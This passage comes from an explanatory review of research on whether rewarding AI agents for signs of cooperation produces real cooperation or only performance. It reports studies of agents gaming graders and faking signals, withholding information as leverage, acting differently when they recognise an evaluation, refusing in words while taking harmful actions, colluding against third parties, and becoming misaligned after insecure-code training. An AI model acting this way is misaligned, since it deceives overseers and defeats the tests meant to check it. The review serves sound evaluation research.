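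*Pedagogical Games* reports that the effect can extend to unrelated environments, where a model trained on moral rewards in purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions. This happened only when the model trained on repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to pay into a common fund. Two-player reciprocity games didn't produce the effect, which suggests that two-player training like that of Tennant and colleagues may be too narrow. The complexity of the games also had to match the model's ability.

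### Partners that respond to exploitation

Another option is to reward an agent only for its own payoff and change who it plays with. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent. In the other half, it played against a randomly drawn fixed strategy that cooperated with a set probability after each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had.

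Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with one another under two training algorithms. They ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, and also when they could see who their partner was, so variety alone wasn't enough to produce cooperation.

Weis and colleagues explain this result in stages, and they tested each one separately:

- Varied, unidentified partners force an agent to work out during the game how its partner behaves and to adapt.
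- An agent that adapts is open to extortion. A new agent trained against a frozen copy learned to push it into cooperating on unequal terms and took the larger share of the payoff.
- When two extorting agents met, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened the habit in both.

This design has no markers to game. If an agent opens with a friendly move and then defects, its partners change their behaviour in response, and the agent loses payoff later in the same game.

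However, this cooperation comes from mutual pressure, so it may not extend to partners that can't apply any. Weis and colleagues show that agents trained against the fixed strategies learn the best response to each one. The best response to a partner that always cooperates is to defect in every round. An agent trained this way might work well with a capable colleague but exploit a trusting one, so it would lack a cooperative disposition. The evidence comes from small networks learning a single game, and it is unclear whether large language models would develop the same way.

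### Useful while it pays

The main limitation of these rewards as evidence of cooperation is that all of them can lead a self-interested agent to help. An agent that cares only about its reward will hand over the file if the handover earns counterfactual credit, and it will look after its partner's payoff if the designer rewards it for doing so. In Malenfant's test with scripted partners, Sol likewise queried only when doing so raised its own payoff.

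*Avalon-M1* (2026) tested a small version of a model trained on a collective reward. At different points in training, the model played a public goods game that was not part of the training. Halfway through training, players gave an average of 81% of their money to the common fund. Soon afterwards this fell to 31%, and by the end of training it had recovered only to about 50%. When players could punish one another, they gave 94–97% throughout training.

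Training for a collective result had therefore not produced steady generosity. The model still gave away about half its money without any threat of punishment, so it wasn't simply selfish. A grader that read only the opening round would have overestimated its generosity. Players gave freely in that round at every stage of training, but in 71% of the later games without punishment, nobody gave anything in the final round.

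When a judge scores the result, that score is also a proxy. Running a team many times averages out random variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Park's judge gave failed code an average of 0.61 and working code 0.73, and it praised the discussion and peer review of teams whose programs failed every test. If such a judge scored the sales project, a message that persuaded the partner to write a more confident report could earn counterfactual credit even if the report's figures were wrong.

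## Rewards tied to cost, commitment and the manner of deciding

Counterfactual credit depends on a judge measuring what a step achieved, and the judge can get that wrong. A designer can instead look for signs of cooperation that would leave an uncooperative agent worse off if it produced them. Economists call this costly signalling. Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with a model in which workers use education to show employers how able they are. Education can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able workers find it too burdensome to be worth the higher wage.

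### When a cost separates agents

Suppose a signal earns the sender trust worth V. Producing the signal costs a cooperative agent s₁ and an uncooperative one s₀. Only the cooperative agent will send it if

s₁ < V < s₀.

Suppose the partner's trust is worth 3 to the cleaning agent in the sales project. The table compares four signals, two of which consist of doing nothing for a while to show commitment.

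| Signal | Cost if the agent cleans the file | Cost if it doesn't | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thank-you message | 0 | 0 | Both |
| One hour spent idle | 2 | 2 | Both |
| Two hours spent idle | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| A list of corrections that survives a spot check | 0.5 | 4 | Only the agent that cleans the file |

Sitting idle for an hour is a real sacrifice, but it doesn't help the partner tell a cooperative agent from one that is only pretending, because both would give up an hour to be trusted. If the sacrifice were doubled, neither would make it. The partner can tell them apart only by the list, which is much easier to produce after cleaning the records than to fake.

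The example assumes that both agents gain equally from trust, but an uncooperative agent may gain more. *Cooperating to show that you care* models helping as a signal that comes before a trust game. The sender chooses whether to help, and the receiver then decides whether to trust the sender, who can repay or betray that trust. Suppose each player gets 1 if the receiver withholds trust and 3 if the sender repays it. If the sender betrays it, the sender gets 5 and the receiver gets nothing. Being trusted then adds 2 to the payoff of a sender that will repay trust and 4 to the payoff of one that will betray it. If helping lowers either sender's payoff by 3, only the one planning a betrayal will help.

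Helping can still be an honest signal if it reveals that the sender has a stake in the receiver's welfare. Suppose one sender values each point the receiver gets at 0.75 of a point of its own, and another doesn't care. Helping takes 5 points from the sender and gives the receiver 6. The first sender values those 6 points at 4.5, so helping leaves it only 0.5 worse off, and it gains 3.5 from being trusted. It also prefers to repay that trust, because repaying is worth 5.25 to it and betrayal is worth 5. The indifferent sender would lose 5 to gain 4, so it doesn't help.

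A signal can be informative even if it benefits nobody. In the model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people contribute to a shared project, and others use those contributions to decide whom to trust. Patient people are more likely both to contribute and to return trust later, so a contribution is good evidence that someone will return trust. The equilibrium conditions don't depend on the size of the project's benefit, and the results hold even if the project benefits nobody. A designer who rewards sacrifice for its own sake could therefore end up with agents that waste effort to look committed. The list of corrections is a better signal partly because the partner can use it.

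### What changes in training

A signalling model assumes that workers' abilities are already fixed and that workers bear the cost of the signal themselves, but neither assumption has to hold for an agent in training.

First, a bonus can offset the cost of the signal. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for the list of corrections, an agent that hasn't cleaned the file earns 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 by faking one. Any bonus above 1 makes faking worthwhile, so the list no longer distinguishes agents that cleaned the file from agents that didn't. Some signals may also cost the agent nothing even without a bonus. An idle hour uses up the developer's computing budget, but it doesn't lower the agent's reward if that reward doesn't depend on time.

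Second, training can change whether the agent cleans the file at all. What matters then is which way of earning the reward requires the agent to give up the least. If cleaning the file reduces the agent's payoff by 1, as helping does in the donation game, the options compare as follows.

| Rewarded signal | Clean the file and signal | Signal without cleaning | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
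| One hour spent idle | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 | Idling |
| A list of corrections | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 4 | Cleaning the file |

The size of the bonus makes no difference here, because the agent collects it either way. A bonus that ruins the list as a test of fixed types can therefore still teach an agent to do the work, provided that faking the signal is more burdensome than doing the work and then signalling. The idle hour doesn't meet this condition, even though it is the more burdensome signal for an agent that cleans the file.

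Training can undo the advantage. If the agent learns to invent convincing corrections at a cost of 1, faking costs less than cleaning. Costly signals are therefore safer for choosing among agents than for training them. A developer comparing outside agents that were not trained on such lists can use the list much as Spence's employers use education. Even where honest work remains the least costly way to earn the reward, the agent may learn to do it only when a grader will see the list, because that policy earns the same reward as helping all the time.

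### Cooperating without looking

Suppose two colleagues agree to help with the sales file, one immediately and the other only after asking what the afternoon's other jobs would pay. Most people would rather rely on the first. In 2015, Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak modelled this preference under the name "cooperate without looking". A version of their model for the sales project shows when the preference makes sense.

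The cleaning agent and its partner work together every day, and the partnership continues to the next day with probability δ. The agent earns an amount a each day it cooperates. Every morning, another client makes the agent a sealed offer to abandon its partner. The offer is small (t₁) with probability p and large (t₂) otherwise. The agent may open the offer before deciding whether to accept it. The partner can see whether the agent opened the offer, and ends the partnership if the agent opens or accepts it.

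Steady cooperation is worth a + δa + δ²a + …, which adds up to a/(1 − δ). An agent that accepts an offer gets the money once and loses the partnership. It therefore does best by cooperating without looking if

a/(1 − δ) > p·t₁ + (1 − p)·t₂.

The partner must also prefer leaving to staying with an agent that looks. If the partner gains b on a day of cooperation and loses h when the agent abandons it, this requires

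p·b < (1 − p)·h.

If a is 1 and δ is 0.8, the partnership is worth 5. If three offers in four are worth 2 and the rest are worth 12, the average offer is worth 4.5. An agent that leaves the offers sealed therefore prefers the partnership, but one that opened an offer of 12 would take it. If the partner gains 1 on a good day and loses 4 on a bad one, it would lose an average of 0.25 a day by staying with an agent that opens its offers, so it does better to leave.

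This works only if the large offers are rare. If four in ten offers were worth 12, the average would rise to 6, and the agent would do best to accept an offer without opening it. It also requires the partner to react when the agent looks. If the partner tolerated looking, the agent could cooperate on ordinary days and still take the large offers when they came.

The agent in this model cares only about its own payoff, so leaving the offer sealed doesn't prove that it is kind. Leaving it sealed protects the partner because the agent can't respond to a temptation it hasn't seen. That protection is hard to reproduce with a language model, because the prompt often shows it all the payoffs from the start. A log of the agent's actions could show whether it requested a price list, but not whether the model weighed figures already in its prompt. A designer could withhold the competing offer until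 the agent has committed itself, but the protection would then come from the task's design.

### How people decide when others are watching

Experiments with people support part of this account. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* reports five experiments on how observers judge people who do or don't weigh the personal costs of an action. As in an earlier study, observers took helping without considering these costs as a sign of trustworthiness. The researchers expected the same result for punishing others, but did not find it.

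The earlier study also found that people are more likely to act without calculating when others observe them, so they can decide this way for show too. When someone skips the calculation to make a good impression, their partner still gets, on that occasion, the protection the model describes. But the behaviour is weak evidence of what that person would do unobserved.

A grader could make the problem worse by rewarding signs of not calculating, such as quick agreement or short deliberation. An agent could learn to produce both without becoming more willing to help. It might also do careless favours that harm others, as some agents did in Choudhury and colleagues' experiments.

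What the agent is thinking about therefore matters. In the experiments on helping and punishing, researchers also studied how observers respond when someone considers the effect on the other person. They expected people to distrust anyone who inflicted harm without first thinking about its effect. In the sales project, a rubric could penalize an agent for asking what else it could earn that afternoon but give it full credit for checking who else uses the file.

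How much an act reveals also depends on whether the person expected to be judged. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, had people choose between a generous and a mean way of dividing money with someone else. Some knew that a trust game would follow and that their choice might matter in it, while others found out only afterwards. Generous choices were most effective at winning trust when people had made them without knowing about the trust game and could not misreport them. When misreporting was possible, participants who had chosen the mean division lied about it and then betrayed the trust they received.

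These findings are about people, so they apply to artificial agents by analogy. They suggest that generosity, like courtesy, is better evidence when the agent had no reason to expect credit for it.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to show directly how they decide. But rewarding how that reasoning looks can make it less informative about what the model intends.

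In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a reinforcement learning run on one of its most advanced models. The guidelines include hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A grader can then score what an agent did but not how it explained itself beforehand. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which graders had access to the reasoning by mistake. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

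### Binding commitments

A designer who can't tell what an agent intends may still be able to change what it gains by letting its partner down. Under a contract, the agents agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does. Suppose the two players in the donation game agree that anyone who withholds help from a player who helps must pay that player 2. The payoffs become:

| | B helps | B withholds |
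|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A withholds** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player earned 1 more by withholding without the contract, but earns 1 more by helping with it, whatever the other does. Any payment larger than the cost of helping is enough, as with a penalty for broken promises. The contract adds no reward from outside, since one player receives exactly what the other pays.

A mediator achieves something similar without payments. Each player can let the mediator choose for it, under a plan that both know in advance. Under one such plan, the mediator helps if both players delegate and withholds if only one does. Each player gets 2 if both delegate. A player that delegates alone can't be exploited, because the mediator withholds help from the other player. Delegating is therefore never worse than withholding, and it is better when the other player also delegates.

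Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediation with two more familiar arrangements, repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same agents play one another for an unknown number of rounds, so each can respond to the others' past behavior. Under reputation, agents meet new partners every round and see a record of those partners' earlier games. The team tested these arrangements in four social dilemmas with six model configurations from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, and the group voted on which to use.

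They also proved that contracts, mediation, repetition and a detailed form of reputation can all support cooperation among self-interested players. For any outcome that every player strictly prefers to a given equilibrium of the original game, each arrangement has an equilibrium that yields that outcome, as long as repeated games are likely enough to continue. But universal defection remains an equilibrium. In the example above, helping is the better choice once the contract is in force, but the players can still refuse to sign it. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether language models will reach the cooperative outcome.

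In the results below, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation of selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners also shown | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with only partners' own records shown | 0.32 | not calculated |
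| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation did best, although the margins of error for mediation and repetition overlap. When no arrangement was in place, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection instead favoured models that could cooperate successfully, and the agents gained nearly all the available benefit. This is encouraging for a designer who worries that optimisation will make agents selfish, but the simulation only changed how common each existing model was and did not train any of them.

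Reputation's poor result is harder to explain, because the theory gives it much the same guarantee. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that some arrangements may be easier for a model to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, but a reputation is a history that the agent has to interpret. Giving agents more history made the result slightly worse. The models also failed to reward good conduct, since they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. A different design might do better, because the experiment gave agents no way to agree on a shared standard for judging one another's records. Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies only to these particular implementations.

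The average for contracts also hides an unequal division of the benefits. Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned only 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A grader that looked only at total welfare would miss that one agent's gains came out of another's earnings.

### Securing behaviour without a disposition

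None of this shows that the models became disposed to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points, and the reasons the models gave most often for cooperating were their own payoff and the strategic equilibrium. The same models mostly defected without an arrangement in place. Tewolde and colleagues call the arrangements "morality-agnostic" because they don't need an agent to value anyone else's welfare.

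That is an advantage for some purposes. In a marketplace where agents from many companies trade, the platform's operator can't retrain them all but may be able to enforce their contracts. The partner in the sales project could then get its file even from an agent that doesn't care about the analysis.

A selfish agent will also help while the contract is in force, so helping reveals little about an agent's disposition. Counterfactual credit has the same disadvantage.

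A designer who relies on contracts therefore has to write good ones. Someone also has to verify what each agent did, collect the payments, and express the agents' gains in a form they can transfer to each other. If the contract for the sales project requires hourly updates, the agent can fulfil it by sending updates without producing a file, just as it could satisfy a badly written rubric. If the contract requires a clean file, the partner will probably get one, but an agent that notices a problem with the partner's figures still has no contractual reason to mention it.

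Tewolde warns that arrangements which help agents reach mutually beneficial outcomes may also help them collude against third parties. For example, two suppliers could keep their prices high by agreeing in a contract that whoever offers a discount must pay the other.

Other arrangements may be easier to game than contracts. Tewolde also describes experiments in which agents receive a score for how similarly they and their partners tend to make decisions. If two agents decide alike, each has some reason to expect the other to match its choice. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity, but it mattered little whether the score came from a meaningful test of strategic behaviour or an arbitrary random control. The agents also tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models. An agent that could inflate its reported similarity might therefore gain its partner's cooperation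 while remaining free to defect.

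## Testing whether cooperation outlasts its reward

A contract or a well-designed reward can make the cleaning agent hand over its file, but the handover doesn't show what the agent would do without that incentive. To find out, a tester has to change a condition under which the agent learned to help and see whether it keeps helping. The table lists five such changes for the sales project.

| Test | Suggests performance | Suggests a disposition | Another explanation for a poor result |
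|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the temptation with better-paid work | Updates continue but handovers stop | Handovers continue while they are worth more to the partner than they cost the agent | The agent misread the payoffs |
| Change the partner | The agent helps only partners that can retaliate | It also helps strangers and trusting partners | It has reason to distrust the newcomer |
| Remove the grader | Handovers stop when nobody will read the log | Handovers continue | The new instructions changed what the agent takes its job to be |
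| Forbid thanks and promises | Handovers stop along with the messages | The file still arrives | The messages carried information the pair needed |
| Compare words with acts | The agent promises more than it delivers | Promises and deliveries match | The agent tried and failed |

A good result can mislead too, because an agent that doesn't notice a temptation will appear to resist it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that cooperation caused by strategic incompetence could give false reassurance.

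### Unable or unwilling

Failing to help counts against an agent only if it could have helped. Yadav and colleagues distinguished inability to help from unwillingness in a setting where agents lost nothing by sharing information and doing so served the group's goal. A public directory listed who held each piece of information, and senders kept a copy of whatever they sent. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking, answering and submitting. The table gives each model's output as a share of that total, first in ordinary play and then with half of the exchange automated.

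| Model | Ordinary play | Agent only answers requests and submits | Agent only asks and submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini looked similar in ordinary play but failed for opposite reasons. Flash shared what it had but was bad at asking and submitting. GPT-5-mini could ask and submit, but its teams did badly when they depended on its answers.

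The separation is imperfect because agents in the middle column still had to submit their own finished tasks. There, o3 submitted only 42.6% of the tasks for which it had all the information. Submitting the rest would have brought it to roughly 36% of the maximum instead of 15.2%, so withholding or delay explains most of the shortfall, but not all of it.

Yadav and colleagues also searched the agents' private reasoning for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's entries and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude. The figure for o3-mini was 0.1%, so its failure to share doesn't look planned.

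A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. GPT-5-mini gained 75% from the bonus but 99% from explicit instructions to ask, send and submit, which suggests that it had partly failed to work out what the goal required. The bonus stayed in place throughout, so these runs don't show whether the models would have kept sharing more after it ended.

### When nobody can retaliate

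The final round of a game tests whether a player resists temptation, because a player that defects there can't suffer for it later. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. The ten-round games included a Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and gave 5 points to a player that defected alone. The prompt included the number of rounds.

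| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99–100% | 56–57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |

People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the final round of such games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and then stopped completely, as we would expect from an agent that cooperates only for later rewards. Claude's result is better evidence of a disposition to cooperate, although Claude defected in more than 40% of final rounds. Affonso cautions that Claude may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of a game. But defecting in the last round takes very little backward reasoning, since the agent only has to notice that no round follows.

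A result for one model may not hold for its successor. The cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 56.8% in version 3, while that of OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o to 6.3% with GPT-5. Affonso tested released models, so the study can't show which part of their training caused these changes.

How much models' cooperation depends on expecting another round also varies by game. *Coopshift* gave models the same scripted history and told them either that the round was the last or that another would follow with 99% probability. In a game about sharing a limited resource, fully trained models showed restraint 25 percentage points more often when told the game would probably continue. In a donation game, the difference was only 4 points and varied widely between models.

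Even a game's numbers and names can affect whether a model cooperates. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing the scale of the payoffs changed how often models cooperated, although the game was formally the same. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", among other changes, and identified a model whose defection depended on recognising the named game instead of calculating from the payoffs. Testers who raise the temptation to defect should therefore use several wordings and payoff scales.

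### New partners and absent observers

Tewolde and colleagues found that repeated play led agents to cooperate, but that this cooperation fell sharply when their partners kept changing. The drop alone doesn't show that the earlier cooperation was performative, because a stranger may be less trustworthy and may never return the favour.

A partner that always cooperates is a cleaner test, because it never retaliates. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on game payoffs with a method called Advantage Alignment. In two of the games, the trained agents earned close to the full cooperative payoff both with copies of themselves and with a partner that always cooperated, and they defected against one that always defected. This is encouraging, since exploiting the partner that always cooperated would have earned them more. But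 that partner behaves just like a cooperative copy until one player defects, so the agents may never have learned that they could exploit it.

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed both the partners and the audience. Ten agents played a public goods game, in some groups alongside one or two programs that always gave everything. Without these programs, contributions tended to decline from round to round, but showing everyone's individual contributions roughly cancelled the decline. After ten rounds, each agent played a single round with nine strangers, and most went back to serving their own interests.

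The team concludes that the agents complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm. Two features of the design weaken that conclusion. Each agent took only a summary of its beliefs into the new game, so it may have lost much of what it had learned. Publishing contributions also shows agents which partners deserve a generous response, so agents that gave more in public may not have been showing off.

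*SODE* (2026) found that being observed had a smaller effect. Publicly recording actions raised cooperation by 11.6 points among reasoning models and by 3.9 points among models trained mainly to follow instructions. In control episodes without information about reputation, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the others 20%. Most of the reasoning models' cooperation therefore didn't depend on a public record, though the researchers still observed those episodes.

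That last problem is hard to avoid. A tester can tell a model that nobody will grade its work, but the model may still treat the task as graded. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites several studies, including *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), that suggest models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. It considers this risk particularly high in simulated dilemmas, which look very different from agents' usual work.

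### Taking away the messages

If the cleaning agent is no longer allowed to send thanks or promises and the file still arrives, that is good evidence that its help didn't depend on those messages. If the file stops arriving, the tester has to rule out that the pair needed the messages to coordinate.

Yadav and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they hid public notices, other agents' revenues and each agent's earlier private reasoning. GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49%, perhaps because it no longer treated the others as competitors. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, perhaps because it had used the public information to coordinate, although the margins of error overlap. A fair test would therefore forbid courtesy and promises but keep a form for reporting facts, such as the file's name, the number of clean records and any known errors.

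### Comparing words with acts

Models often describe themselves as more generous than they are. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic on average but acted altruistically 65.6% of the time. The study suggests that training may reward models for expressing concern for others but not for acting on it, which would be close to performative cooperation. It did not test this explanation, and a general tendency to agree with flattering descriptions could produce the same gap. Some models acted more altruistically than they rated themselves, including Llama 3.1 8B, which did so by 17 points.

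*Lumen-bench* (2026) found a starker mismatch in models that use software tools. It examined 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call in response to a risky request. In 8.57% of them, according to a judge, the model objected or refused in words while carrying out the harmful action. For Llama 4 Scout, the share was about half. These cases concern safety and apply to cooperation by analogy, but a grader that read only the text would have made the same mistake as the manager who skimmed the cleaning agent's log.

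An agent can act as it said it would and still be uncooperative, for example by saying it won't help and then not helping. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Grok cooperated only 16% of the time when playing without communication or a manager, but its deception rate was just 0.9%. The tester should also score each agent's own choice because, as *From Apology to Action* points out, mutual cooperation can fail even when the agent being studied didn't let its partner down.

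### Longer histories

Most games used to test language models last ten rounds or fewer, which may be too short to show whether cooperation holds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds each copy could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of its Prisoner's Dilemma choices when it saw the last two rounds, but in only 20.6% when it saw the last 80.

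When the team replaced the real history with invented records of cooperation of the same length, much of the cooperation returned, so the models had been reacting mainly to the history's content, not its length. Reacting to a partner's past defections can be reasonable, so the decline doesn't prove that the earlier cooperation was for show. But a model that can't recover from one accidental defection would work poorly with others, because that defection could start a long series of reprisals.

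Liu, Li and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B to imitate examples of reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds. All the examples came from one public goods game, and the team selected them for their reasoning, not the choice that followed. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rose in all four games, including three it had not trained on, by between 14.7 and 79.3 points.

This is some of the best evidence that training on visible steps can change what agents do in new situations. However, 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, so the model could have learned from the choices as well as the reasoning. The agents were also instructed to maximise their long-term reward, which cooperation can increase in a long game, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would help at its own expense.

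### What post-training changes

*Coopshift* traced cooperation through the stages of training in seven model families. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it to imitate demonstrations, and finally optimise it for rewards or people's preferences. Extending the visible history from 2 to 40 rounds lowered cooperation by about 1 point in base models, 8 points after training on demonstrations and 11 points after the final stage.

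Models from the later training stages also cooperated less overall. With 40 rounds visible, base models helped about 54% of the time in the donation game, compared with 13–16% after training on demonstrations and 9–12% after the final stage. But training may not have removed a cooperative disposition, because the base models helped equally often whether the total benefit to others was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times, much as a model choosing almost at random would. Random choice can't explain all of their behavior, though, since they did respond to the cost of volunteering in another game.

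In the volunteering game, the final stage raised cooperation by 2.7 points in one-shot play but lowered it by 7.3 points in repeated play, and the shift went in the same direction in all seven families. Testing only single decisions would therefore have given a different impression of that stage. The study shows how ordinary post-training relates to cooperation. It doesn't show what rewarding only markers of cooperation would do, because none of these developers did that.

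### When the team succeeds anyway

The analysis may still be correct even if the partner has to ask five times for the sales file and then repeats half the data cleaning. A score for the finished task would not reflect the wasted work.

*Collab-Overcooked* (2025) is a benchmark in which agents work in separate parts of a simulated kitchen and can each perform different actions, so they have to communicate and exchange items to finish. *Beyond Task Success* adds layouts in which either agent could complete the task alone. It also measures how many actions are redundant, how quickly partners respond, how many requests go unfulfilled, whether messages are useful, and how results change with the partner.

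Across three model families, teams with high success rates often repeated work and answered requests late or not at all. Results also depended strongly on which model took which role. Prompting agents to consider what their partner knew improved some measures but didn't reliably fix these problems.

The agents shared a goal, so these failures may reflect poor coordination more than unwillingness. The measures would still be useful for testing willingness. The requests that the cleaning agent left unanswered would have shown its failure to help even if its partner had finished the analysis alone. Layouts that make help optional are especially informative because an agent that helps in them isn't doing so merely to keep its own task from failing.

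### Good conduct that depends on context

Training can also improve a model's conduct in some contexts and leave it unchanged in others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on code with hidden security flaws. Such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Mixing in ordinary helpful conversations seemed to prevent this. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time.

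But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a harmless format that resembled the insecure code, the rate rose to 25.0%. Models trained on the code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and honest conversations also still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues related to code. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025) had earlier found context-dependent misalignment in a model after training on human feedback.

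Training a model on examples of aligned behaviour can even make it less aligned in the area those examples cover. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained four models on such examples in three areas, and misalignment rose in the matching evaluation every time. A small Llama model, for instance, gave misaligned answers on privacy in 31.2% of cases after privacy training, compared with 13% after safety training. Misalignment did not rise considerably on broad tests of alignment.

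Neither study concerns cooperation, but by analogy, an agent trained to be considerate in conversation might still withhold files when it works with tools, and a general test of cooperativeness might miss this. Testers should therefore test the agent in the format and with the tools it uses in its real work.

### An experiment that would test the idea directly

No published experiment appears to have rewarded agents only for markers of cooperation and then measured whether they had a cooperative disposition. The closest studies each address part of this question. Yu and colleagues rewarded rapport but gave agents no costly choice, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* rewarded payoffs, and Liu, Li and colleagues used imitation instead of a reward.

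A direct test could adapt Yadav and colleagues' information exchange. Two agents have separate tasks and can send each other free-form messages. Answering a request takes a step that the agent could spend on its own task, so it lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. A program checks whether the information arrived and was correct, so the main result doesn't depend on a judge.

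The agent has to care about what it loses by cooperating. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) suggests relying on models' willingness to play along with rewards in a scenario, or training them to value a fictitious currency. Rewarding every group for its own task would be simpler. The experiment would then train five groups, all starting from copies of the same model.

| Group | Extra reward | Purpose |
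|---|---|---|
| Own task | None | Baseline |
| Markers | Thanks, promises and acknowledgements, scored from messages alone | Main test |
| Placebo | An irrelevant feature, such as numbering each line | Shows the effect of rewarding any message feature |
| Verified help | Correct information that reaches the partner | Shows whether the model can learn to help |
| Both | Markers and verified help | Shows whether markers add anything to rewarded help |

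Each group should train in two versions, one where helping reduces an agent's reward by 1 and one without that penalty, so that a habit of helping has a fair chance to develop. At least eight training runs per group would help separate the effect of the reward from luck. All groups should get the same amount of training, and every prompt should include a notice that a reviewer will read the log.

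The tests would then use a new type of task and give no extra rewards:

- **Temptation:** the cost of helping varies from 0 to 4 while the benefit stays at 3. An agent that acts for joint benefit should help at a cost of 2 and decline at 4.
- **Partner:** the agent meets a copy of itself, a different model, and a partner that always helps.
- **Grader:** the prompt says that nobody will review the log. A comparison prompt changes an unrelated sentence, in case any new wording affects the agent.
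- **Marker:** the agent can communicate only through a form for facts.
- **Words and acts:** the program compares each promise with what the partner receives.

To check competence, the system would also automate the requests and make help free. The main measure is the share of requests that the agent answers correctly when the benefit exceeds the cost. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 independent decisions per group. Decisions from one trained model aren't independent, so the analysis should treat each training run as a single observation.

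| Hypothesis | Predicted result for the markers group |
|---|---|
| Training produces only performance | More markers, but no more help than the own-task group |
| Markers displace help | More markers and less help than the own-task group |
| Markers teach a habit of helping | More help than the own-task and placebo groups, even without a grader or free messages |
| The agent helps to please the grader | More help only when the prompt announces a review |
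| The agent can't do the task | Little help even when it is free and requests are automated |

The first hypothesis predicts no difference in help between the markers group and the own-task group, but the same result could also occur because the training was too short or the new tasks were too hard. The verified-help group is a control for these problems. If it also doesn't help more than the own-task group in the new tasks, the markers group's failure is only weak evidence about markers.
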